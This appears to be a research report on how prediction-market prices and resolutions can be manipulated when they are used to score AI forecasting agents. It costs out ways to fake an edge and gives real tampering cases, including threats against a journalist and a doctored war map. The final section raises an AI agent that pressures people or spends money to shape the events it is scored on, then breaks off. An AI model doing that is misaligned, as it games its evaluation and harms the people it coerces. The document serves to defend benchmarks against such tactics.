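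Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. If 1.7 million people each tried to double their money 16 times in a row on fair coin tosses, about 26 would succeed. An agent that makes hundreds of small bets is much less likely to get that rich by luck, but outsiders would need its full trading record to check that it bet that way.

A small share of accounts makes most of the profit on these exchanges. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits on the 2026 midterms, about $23 million, while more than half of accounts lost money. Some of the winners are probably skilled. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study of 1.7 million accounts, which found that about 3% made profits persistently and that their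 trades predicted later prices and outcomes. Anyone judging an AI trader should check whether its profits also persist, starting from a date chosen in advance.

The founder also told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. If that is right, the same agent would earn less if it entered Kalshi a year later, even if its forecasts were just as good.

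### Minimum-liquidity rules

Organisers often exclude thin markets. Bürgi and colleagues required at least $1,000 of trading and a final spread of no more than 20 cents. Wang and colleagues' agent skips markets below a liquidity threshold, and Zhang and colleagues gave their Polymarket agents search tools that filter by liquidity and volume. Such rules make it more likely that an agent can buy at the price it sees, and they also remove many of the prices that take the least money to move.

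But a rule based on total trading can miss the problem, because a market that attracted a million dollars last month may have almost nothing on offer today. A better rule for a trading test would require a certain number of contracts within a few cents of the midpoint when the agent places its order. Organisers also have to apply the rule at that moment, because using the final volume will favour questions that became newsworthy later, which nobody could have known when the agent made its forecast.

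A high threshold also changes which questions the test covers. A minimum of $10,000 would have removed 87% of the congressional markets in August 2026 and more than half of Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi contracts. The remaining markets are mostly about famous races and big sporting events, where many people are already forecasting and an agent has the least to add. Organisers who only want probabilities don't need to exclude the other markets, because an agent can forecast an obscure race without buying anything. They can score those forecasts against the outcome and ignore the unreliable market price.

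## Can traders distort the prices used to score agents?

An agent's edge over the market depends partly on the market price, which anyone with a trading account can move. Price manipulation means trading to push a price away from the level that traders' information supports.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and its contract trades at $0.60. An agent that copies the price has an expected edge of zero. But if someone pushes the price down to $0.40 just as the organisers record it, the same forecast of 0.60 has an expected edge of (0.40 − 0.60)² − (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.04. That is more than the 0.01 to 0.03 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect from skilled agents on busy contracts.

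Other traders may notice that the price is wrong and push it back. Economists disagree about how reliably and how quickly they do so.

### The argument that manipulators improve prices

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Suppose a candidate's supporter buys her contracts until they cost 80 cents, while well-informed traders think they are worth 60. Those traders can sell at 80 and expect to make 20 cents on each contract at the supporter's expense. Traders who expect manipulators have more to gain from studying the race, and their trades bring what they learn into the price.

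*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators to noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to a contract's value. According to the post, markets with more noise traders generally have more accurate prices because informed traders are drawn in to profit from them.

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator wants both a profit and a price near some target, which the other traders don't know. If the other traders expect an upward push of 10 points on average, they allow for it, and the average push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push adds noise, but it also gives informed traders more profit to gain, and the resulting increase in accuracy can outweigh the noise.

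This conclusion depends on the other traders having enough money and time. An earlier version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit. Real traders have limited budgets and dislike big losses. The blog post also distinguishes the overall effect of having manipulators in a market from the effect of one manipulator's trades while everyone else's actions stay the same. If organisers record the price at an announced time, a manipulator can trade seconds beforehand and leave nobody time to react. The recorded price would then be wrong even if manipulators make prices more accurate on average.

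A larger number of informed traders may not help if they mistake the manipulator for another informed trader. In a study of share prices, Aggarwal and Wu (2006) argue that when more people seek information, competition for shares increases, which makes it easier for manipulators to trade.

### Laboratory markets

The early experiments favoured Hanson's side. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran markets in which some traders earned a bonus for a high median price. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes this result but points out that the manipulators bore their own trading losses, so each would have preferred to let the others push up the price.

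Deck and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to give manipulation its best chance of working. Eight traders exchanged contracts worth either 100 or 0 at the end of a three-minute period. Each received a private hint that was right two-thirds of the time. In most periods they faced a manipulator who knew the contracts' final value and held a third of all the cash. The manipulator earned money only by misleading a group of forecasters watching the market, and lost nothing from bad trades.

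Without a manipulator, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the price justified by all eight hints together. The correlation was 0.59 when the traders had extra cash equal to the manipulator's, and 0.02 when manipulators took part, which made prices useless. Forecasters new to such experiments did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the truth.

The manipulators also made a profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they traded, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average. This is the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's account, in which informed traders profit from manipulators by correcting the price.

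The experiment shows that a manipulator with enough money can ruin a market, but it is weak evidence about how often this would happen. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, and few people could supply a third of the money in a busy Polymarket contract.

Suspicion of manipulation can make a market price less useful even when nobody has manipulated it. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies. An agent that has read about manipulated markets might also rely too little on prices.

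### Election markets

In real election markets, traders have usually corrected manipulated prices within a day. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, tested this on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, before the 2000 US presidential election. They made 11 sets of trades, choosing the side from a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index so that the trades carried no information about the race. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, and staked a total of $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. On average, half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

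Iowa ran two linked markets on the election, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one of them, the price in the other hardly moved. This suggests that other traders did not mistake the trades for news.

In a much larger attack on 15 October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold contracts on President Bush's re-election, and the price fell from 54 to 10 cents on the dollar in about three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. The attack took about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the trader would have lost a little over 10% of that by buying the contracts back immediately.

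It failed to change traders' minds. But if an organiser had recorded the price at its lowest, an agent that reported the earlier price of 54% would have had an expected edge of 0.44² ≈ 0.19, assuming that 54% was right.

A trader with enough money can hold a price in place for hours. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange where people staked over $230 million on the race. One anonymous trader lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney. On the afternoon of the election, the market had offers to sell more than 35,000 Barack Obama contracts at 70–71% of their full value, and bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28–30%. Most of these orders came from this trader. The price of an Obama contract could not rise above 71% until other traders had bought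 all the contracts on offer.

From 7.30 p.m. the trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes, and Obama's price on Intrade stayed at about 70% while it climbed on the rival exchange Betfair. Buying all the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer money to Intrade quickly enough. At about 9 p.m., as voting ended in the last swing state, the trader withdrew and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

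Rothschild and Sethi think the trader probably wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger. They can't rule out that the trader believed Romney would win, although someone who believed that could have bought Romney contracts for less on Betfair. The motive makes no difference to an evaluation that uses the price. The trader's losses gave informed traders the reward that Hanson and Oprea describe, but those traders could not get enough money into the market in time to correct the price that evening.

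### Small markets on Manifold

Distortions last much longer in small markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, which supplies some of ForecastBench's questions. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points, or leave it alone.

Prices in the two groups of markets the researchers had pushed started 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so traders had undone only 44% of the push by then. In markets that had not yet resolved, traders had undone 41%.

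During the experiment, Manifold users could donate their play-money winnings to charity at 100 units to the dollar. To check whether stronger incentives would help prices recover, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Prices again moved part of the way back, but the pushes still had a visible effect after six days.

The results differ from Rhode and Strumpf's partly because Iowa's presidential contracts had about a thousand active traders and a great deal of outside information, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. Within Manifold, busier markets also recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. The difference was larger when markets were split by trading over the previous 24 hours, with about 51% undone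 in those above the median and 19% in the rest.

Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to explain why a price may never fully recover from manipulation. They simulate eleven cautious traders whose estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, the traders undo only about 40% of the push because none of them wants to risk enough to undo the rest. They undo less if they also treat the price as evidence about the event, and nothing if they adopt the price as their own estimate.

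A 5-point push looks like a response to ordinary news, unlike a 44-point fall in three minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their small pushes may have lasted because the resulting prices still looked plausible, and that a patient manipulator could do better with repeated trades.

### What a false edge would cost

In the Manifold experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point push would have cost more than $2. Pushing one of the remaining markets from 60% to 40% would have cost about $6 at most, by the simplest version of the platform's pricing formula. In the markets with redeemable currency, a 4-point push cost $15.72 on average, which implies about $75 for a push from 60% to 40%.

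The manipulator can expect to get most of that money back. If the true chance is 60%, someone who buys No contracts as the price falls pays an average of 50 cents for contracts worth 40, so the expected loss is 20% of the stake, or about $15. The manipulator could also sell the contracts back to Manifold's automatic dealer after the organisers had recorded the price, and would lose only the fees if nobody else had traded in the meantime.

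An agent with a false edge of 0.04 needs about 150 predictions to have an 80% chance of looking significantly better than the market. At $15 per prediction, the expected cost is about $2,250. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that a consistently positive edge over many rounds is strong evidence of real information, but this holds only if the agent's developer has not been trading. They also argue that developers need a verified record to license or sell an agent, so a developer might consider the expense worthwhile.

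Manipulation costs much more on the busy Polymarket contracts that Foresight Arena uses. If traders are bidding for 50,000 contracts, spread evenly between 60 and 40 cents, a manipulator who wants to push the price from 60 to 40 cents has to sell to all of them, at an average of 50 cents. If the contracts are worth 60 cents, the manipulator expects to lose 10 cents on each, or $5,000 for a single question.

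A trader may be able to cause a smaller distortion without buying anything. Foresight Arena's reference price is the midpoint at the forecasting deadline. If the best bid and ask are 55 and 65 cents, a small offer to sell at 56 cents lowers the midpoint from 60 to 55.5, and the trader can cancel the offer after the deadline. The gain is only 0.045² ≈ 0.002. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, open bids and asks remained informative even when prices did not, because manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks. But those manipulators, unlike someone attacking Foresight Arena, were not trying to move a midpoint.

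Distorting the reference price can make an agent appear to beat the market when it doesn't. It does not change the order of agents that answered the same questions, but on a leaderboard like ForecastBench's it can move an agent above others that answered different questions.

A manipulator could also mislead rival agents that read the market price before forecasting. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the manipulator moves the price from $0.60 to $0.40. Rivals that copy the price would then have expected Brier scores 0.04 worse than if it had stayed at $0.60. The manipulator's own agent would avoid this loss because it would be set up to ignore the price.

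Trading tests have a related weakness when they value open positions at the market price. An agent that holds 1,000 Yes contracts in a thin market can add $40 to its reported balance by lifting the price 4 points just before the test ends. If this cost $15.72, as such a push did on Manifold, it would be an easy way to improve a return.

None of these papers reports an attack on the reference price of an AI benchmark. A brief attack would be hard to detect afterwards if the organisers had kept only the price at the deadline.

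### Wash trading

In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with accomplices to make a market look busy without taking a real risk. Rhode and Strumpf found 27 accusations of wash bets or bluffs in New York newspapers from the 1880s to the 1940s. In a bluff, someone offered a bet and withdrew it when another person accepted. The alleged wash bets and bluffs had little or no effect on the election odds. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2025 that wash trading had made up a substantial share of the volume on Polymarket.

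Fake trades at the current price do not change the price, but they raise trading volume, which organisers often use to choose questions, as Foresight Arena does. Someone could therefore inflate the volume of a thinly traded contract until the organisers selected it, then move its price cheaply.

On an exchange with Kalshi's fees, trading 20,000 contracts with an accomplice at 50 cents would cost about $440 in fees. A developer who wants to get a market into the question set could afford that, though the trades would leave a record that organisers could check.

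Manipulation can raise volume even without fake trades. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, periods with a manipulator averaged 26 trades, compared with 16 in other periods. A rule that favours contracts with sudden activity may therefore also favour manipulated ones.

### AI agents as traders

Bots have traded in prediction markets for years. On Intrade in 2012, 40 accounts that mostly exploited brief inconsistencies between prices did 16% of the trading, and the fastest must have used algorithms. Bots also did a large share of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

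Ordinary investors can now use AI agents to trade on prediction markets. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the investing app Public began offering such agents for Kalshi contracts in September. A user describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the user approves the rules before they run. The agent carries out the user's plan rather than forming a new opinion before each trade. The article gives no figure for the share of Kalshi's trading done by AI agents.

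More AI traders could make manipulation harder. They can watch thousands of obscure markets at night for very little money, and Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders watching the market. But AI traders could also make manipulation easier if they copy the market price, as GPT-4.5 nearly did on ForecastBench. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a market full of traders who copy the price would never correct a manipulated price.

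Collusion is another possible problem. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which informed trading algorithms learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another, and they earned more than they would have under competition. Prices then reflected less of the algorithms' information. Whether language-model agents would do the same on Kalshi is an open question, but if they did, the market would become easier to beat.

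A market with many AI traders is also a poor measure of human forecasting. Suppose people put an event at 50% and AI models correctly put it at 60%. When only people trade, the price is $0.50 and an AI agent has an expected edge of 0.01. If AI traders have enough money to move the price halfway to their estimate, the price rises to $0.55 and the edge falls to 0.0025. The agent's lead over the market shrinks by three-quarters even though neither its forecasts nor people's have changed.

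AI traders can also make the models' mistakes look smaller. If the true chance in this example is 50%, the AI agent has an edge of −0.01 against the human price but only −0.0075 against the mixed price. To test whether AI forecasts better than people, organisers have to recruit people to answer the same questions, as Metaculus does with its professionals.

### Protecting the reference price

Organisers can average the price over a period before the deadline. Moving the price by 20 points for three minutes changes a 24-hour average by only 0.04 points. To move the average by the full 20 points, a manipulator has to hold the price down all day while other traders profit by betting against the manipulator, as they did against the Romney bettor.

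Averaging also creates a false edge, though a smaller one, when there is news. If the true chance and the price both jump from 40% to 60% halfway through the day, the day's average price is $0.50, and an agent that copies the latest price gets an expected edge of 0.01. Averaging over the last hour would usually be a better compromise than averaging over a day.

Another defence is to record the price at a secret, random moment, so that a manipulator doesn't know when to trade. This is less effective than averaging if the manipulator can keep the price distorted for a while. Suppose the price is 20 points too low for a quarter of the period. The average is then 5 points too low, which gives a false edge of 0.05² = 0.0025. A random moment has a 25% chance of catching the full distortion, which gives an expected false edge of 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

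Deck and colleagues' experiment included a form of random timing. In a fifth of cases, forecasters could no longer update their bets after an unannounced point in the last two minutes, and everyone knew this could happen. The manipulators succeeded anyway, probably because they could keep trading for the full three minutes. Averaging prices or keeping the scoring time secret would not stop someone from moving the price in a quiet Manifold market a week in advance, because most of the distortion would remain.

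Liquidity floors exclude markets that a few dollars can move, though wash trading can get a thin market past a floor based on volume. A high floor doesn't guarantee a reliable price, as Intrade's presidential market shows. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a price push of a given size might last longer in a very large market, because it costs more to undo and looks more like real information, but nobody appears to have tested this.

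Organisers can also forbid entrants to trade in the contracts they forecast. This is worth doing because it makes the tactic count as cheating and hardly burdens honest forecasters. The rule is hard to enforce in Foresight Arena, because a developer could trade from a different blockchain address. It is less necessary when the organisers choose and run the models themselves, and it would be useless in a test like Prediction Arena, where trading is the task.

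Using prices from several exchanges gives some protection against manipulation when the same contract trades on each. Rothschild and Sethi note that Intrade's prices were easy to recognise as outliers next to Betfair's, and that forecasts averaged across exchanges were especially accurate in 2012. A median would be safer than an average. If the price is $0.40 on one exchange and $0.60 and $0.61 on two others, the median is $0.60, so a manipulator would have to move at least two markets.

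The simplest protection is to rank agents by their Brier scores on a common set of questions, because these scores are calculated without the market price. Organisers would still need a price that is hard to distort to judge whether the winner had beaten the market. They would also have to show every agent the same price, recorded before any entrant knew which contracts the organisers had chosen.

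## Have people changed events or rulings to win their bets?

Bettors have threatened a war correspondent to make him rewrite a report, and French prosecutors are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors used to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. These are suspected cases of outcome manipulation, which means trying to influence an event or its resolution to win a bet or improve a score.

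To win a bet, someone can change the event itself, the source the exchange consults to find out what happened, or the ruling. Most of the suspected cases involve the source, probably because a sensor, a map or a news article is easier to change than a battle or the weather.

### Changing the event

Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts on what would be said on the 30 October 2025 earnings call of Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong told listeners that he had been watching the market and added the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3", which made the Yes contracts on those words pay out. Bettors thanked him online. Traders had put just over $80,000 into Kalshi's market and less than $4,000 into Polymarket's, according to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*.

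Armstrong said he did it spontaneously after a colleague posted a link to the market. Coinbase says it forbids employees to bet on markets about the company, and there is no evidence that he or anyone else there did. Without a bet, this was a joke rather than manipulation, but he could just as easily have done it for money.

Earnings-call contracts are also the ones where language models seemed to add information to the market price, by reading company documents. No document would have helped them predict Armstrong's list. An agent that gave "web3" a 10% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81, even if 10% was the right forecast given the available evidence.

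Larger events take more money or power to change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz told Responsible Statecraft that a bettor could pay someone to escalate a conflict, but the article, *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, does not describe a case of this.

### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris depended on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, as Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports. A similar jump of 4°C had occurred on the evening of 6 April. Each spike set the official high for the day. Bets on the two days' contracts totalled about $1.4 million, with each day drawing more than double the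 usual amount.

One trader staked $119 on the 15 April contracts and profited by $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That implies a price of about half a cent per contract. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that a user made almost €30,000 on the 6 April contract.

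Polymarket switched its later contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport, but Mealha writes that it let the existing results stand and refunded nobody. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the original station and filed a complaint for tampering. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. Tampering seems likely, because humidity at the station plunged as the temperature rose, and the neighbouring stations recorded nothing unusual. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer is speculation.

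Prediction Arena's agents traded mostly weather contracts on Kalshi, so the condition of a few weather instruments could greatly affect a similar test. Organisers who write their own questions from weather records face the same problem, even if they have no connection with an exchange. A question about the high in Paris on 15 April would have had the wrong answer wherever it appeared.

### The map of Myrnohrad

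In November 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture a road intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. According to the rules reproduced on Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket, the intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank.

Someone at the Institute for the Study of War edited its map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The contract resolved Yes, paying some bettors a reported 33,000% profit. The edit was gone by the next morning. Press reports put the money in the market at $1.3 million. Struct shows $289,000 for the 15 November contract, so the larger figure may include contracts with other deadlines.

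ISW (2025) apologised for what it called an unauthorised edit but did not mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the false advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on the 15th, many hours earlier. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. ISW has not confirmed the firing, and none of these reports shows that whoever edited the map had placed a bet.

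Under the contract's rules, temporary errors in the map did not count, but the market still paid out on one. The window for objections is two hours, so a false entry has to last only a few hours to affect the payout. ISW now labels the map as unfinished while its staff are editing it and as final when they are done. If the contract had relied on the final version, it would have resolved No.

### Threats against a journalist

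On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forest outside the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short post. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules excluded intercepted missiles, even if the debris landed in Israel, so people who had bet "No" wanted Fabian to write that only fragments had fallen.

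In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) reports that the first emails were polite, but that someone then circulated a forged reply in which he appeared to accept the correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him $900,000, described Fabian's family in detail and threatened his life.

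Fabian told The Washington Post (*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026) that he considered giving in to the bettors because the detail hardly mattered to most readers. He decided that they would only make more demands, and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. The contract was still in dispute on 16 March, although traders heavily favoured Yes.

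The attempt failed only because Fabian refused. A small correction to a brief report would have drawn little attention, so other attempts could easily have succeeded unnoticed.

About $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March. While people argued over the ruling, traders bet another $7 million. Bloomberg's *Missile Dispute, Reporter Threats Expose Prediction Market Risk* (2026) calculates that more than 90% of the betting came after the event. By then, traders were forecasting how Polymarket's voters would rule.

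Organisers who choose contracts by recent trading volume, as Foresight Arena does, can end up choosing contracts whose events are already over, because a dispute can make such a contract one of the busiest on the exchange. An agent that forecasts it is then predicting a vote. Organisers can avoid this by accepting only contracts whose event date is still ahead.

### How UMA holders vote

A Polymarket question goes to a vote of UMA token holders only after people have disputed two proposed outcomes in a row. The two sides then have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence in UMA's Discord chat channels. Voting takes about another 48 hours, and holders with more tokens have more votes. If the rules are unclear, Polymarket can publish a clarification for voters to consider, but it isn't allowed to change the question's basic intent.

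The best-known disputed vote concerned a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. By late March 2025, traders had put about $7 million into it. The two countries had not reached an agreement, but someone proposed resolving the contract as Yes. The proposal was challenged and put to a vote, and the ruling was Yes. ForkLog (2025), citing the journalist Colin Wu, reports that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. The contract's price rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March (CoinMarketCap, *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly*). Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

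Users accused the large holder of voting to win a bet. That may be true, but the holder's quarter of the votes was not enough to win alone. Even if a simple majority was enough, at least a third of the remaining votes must also have gone to Yes. Some of those voters may have read the contract differently, or voted Yes because they expected it to win.

Voters sometimes use the market price to decide what a ruling should be, although the price is meant to forecast the ruling. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a dispute about whether a military strike had met a contract's conditions. The first vote ended in near deadlock. Several users then argued for Yes because the market price and most of the votes already favoured it, and Yes received 95.89% in the repeat vote. In such a dispute, someone who manipulates the price could also influence the vote.

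Voters may also have bets on the contracts they judge. *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* (Miller, 2026) estimates that almost 20% of voters have financial ties to the outcome. Such a conflict of interest would disqualify a judge in court, but it does not show that these voters voted for their own side.

Many disputes involve no tampering. In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether an agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal. The agreement included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme for later talks, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. An agent could forecast the negotiations perfectly and still score badly if voters interpreted "permanent" differently than it did.

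### Kalshi's own rulings

Kalshi rules on its contracts itself instead of holding a token vote. The choice of exchange can matter a lot, as it did when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. Kalshi does not allow markets tied directly to deaths, so it offered refunds on bets that he would be ousted instead of paying out in the usual way, Fortune (2026) reports. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would be "out" by 28 February, with more than $115 million in bets. On 3 March it had still not paid either side because traders were arguing about the timing of the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

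Suppose two agents, one on each exchange, had both given a 90% chance that Khamenei would lose power by that date. Their forecasts would have been equally good, but one test's contract would have been refunded and the other's would have been unresolved.

In-house rulings remove the risk that a large token holder will swing the vote. But they give one company the final say on contracts it earns fees from, and they don't protect against false thermometer readings.

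### Ordinary mistakes

Vague wording and honest errors probably spoil far more questions than tampering does. About 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, meaning that the platform cancels them without scoring anyone (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). Annulment protects scores from doubtful rulings, but it probably removes more questions about wars and negotiations than about sport or share prices, which would leave questions that are easier to settle and less varied.

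Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* points out that Polymarket's system assumes someone is available to dispute a wrong proposal, and discusses a baseball contract, on the Astros against the Dodgers, that ended with the wrong ruling. If a contract has little money in it, there may be nobody watching to catch a mistake in time.

Organisers increasingly use AI models to resolve questions because checking by hand is slow. Bosse and colleagues found that a careful human ruling took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, their 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. They instead had three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed.

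An expert then checked 100 of the rulings and found four mistakes. The system had confused yes and no in two of them, and in the other two it had ruled on questions it should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The Gemini agents never recommended annulment. They tended to accept search result snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary of the same work, adds that agents have trouble confirming that something did not happen. If a search for an obscure committee's decision finds nothing, the committee may not have published one, or the search engine may have missed it.

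Using several copies of one model as the judge gives limited protection against wrong rulings, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. It could also favour a forecaster built on that model, if both misread a question in the same way. Gemini made most of the rulings in the test, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134 against GPT-5's 0.149. Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain this gap. If 2% of yes/no rulings were wrong, nearly all of them would have to favour Gemini strongly to produce a difference of 0.015. Shared mistakes could more easily decide a closer contest, and organisers can easily use a different developer's model as the judge.

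### Insider trading

Insiders can win bets without changing the outcome, because they already know what will happen. US prosecutors have charged a special forces soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He denies the charge, and Der Standard's *Profiting from War* reports that the court scheduled his trial for December. Israel has indicted a reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet before the war with Iran in June 2025.

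*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) looks for the same pattern across the exchange. Longshots, bets on outcomes priced as unlikely, won 52% of the time in markets on military and defence matters, a much higher rate than in other political markets. Successful longshots were especially common in the last twelve hours. Some of these bettors may have read the news faster, so the figures do not show how many were insiders. But if prices had reflected everything traders knew, longshots would have lost most of the time.

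Insiders make a market harder to beat for anyone who relies on public evidence. Suppose that evidence puts an event at 10%, and an insider who knows the outcome trades before the organisers record the price. If the event is going to happen, the insider pushes the price up to $0.40, and an agent that forecasts 0.10 has an edge over the market of 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. If not, the insider pushes the price down to $0.02, and the agent's edge is about −0.01. Over many such questions, the agent's average edge is about −0.054, even though it made the best possible use of the public evidence. If one question in five had an insider, the agent's overall average would fall by about 0.011, which is enough to cancel a skilled agent's expected edge at the lower end of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's range.

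An agent that copies the insider's price has an edge of zero, so insider trading also makes copying look better than analysis. Private information can also make an agent look better at forecasting than it is. If an AI company enters its own agent in a test that asks when the company will release its next model, an employee could put the date in the prompt. The forecast would be excellent but would be no evidence of how well the agent forecasts other events. Organisers should exclude questions about the entrants and their close partners.

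### Questions that are hard to tamper with

A trader who buys n contracts at m dollars each and then forces the outcome makes a profit of n(1 − m) dollars. Longshots offer the most profit per dollar staked, as the $119 bet in Paris shows. The questions most at risk of manipulation are therefore those where one person or device could cause a very unlikely outcome and enough contracts are on offer to make that worthwhile.

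Events that depend on many people acting independently are harder to manipulate. Changing the winner of a national election would usually mean changing thousands of votes, while Armstrong needed only a few seconds to change an outcome. Organisers could exclude questions about what a named person will say or post, or at least report scores on them separately.

They can also require several sources. If a question uses the median of three weather stations, a false reading at one still leaves the result between the readings at the other two. The Myrnohrad contract named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only as a substitute if ISW's was unavailable. If it had required both maps to show the capture, a cheat would have had to alter two organisations' work. The sources have to be independent, though. If three newspapers all quote Fabian's report, anyone who got him to change it might have changed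 all three.

Organisers of a forecasting test cannot limit what strangers bet on an exchange, but they can avoid longshots with large sums on offer. They can also make their own rulings. Since they don't have to decide who gets paid, as Polymarket does, they can wait a week, consult other sources and correct the record. This does not work when agents are scored on trading profits, which follow the exchange's ruling even when it is wrong.

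Organisers should set a rule for which results to recheck before they see the scores, because otherwise they might correct only the errors that hurt a favoured agent. They could, for example, recheck every disputed contract and every one that paid out after trading below 10 cents on its last day. Rechecking would probably have caught the false temperature in Paris, because other stations disagreed with it, and the false advance in Myrnohrad, which had vanished from the map by morning. It would not have changed the result of the Coinbase contracts, because Armstrong did say the words.

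## Could an AI agent shape the outcomes it is scored on?

An AI agent that can send email, post online or spend money could try to influence outcomes as bettors have, for example by pressing a journalist to change a report. A proper score would reward it for succeeding. The proof that proper scores favour honesty assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

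### How scores reward influence

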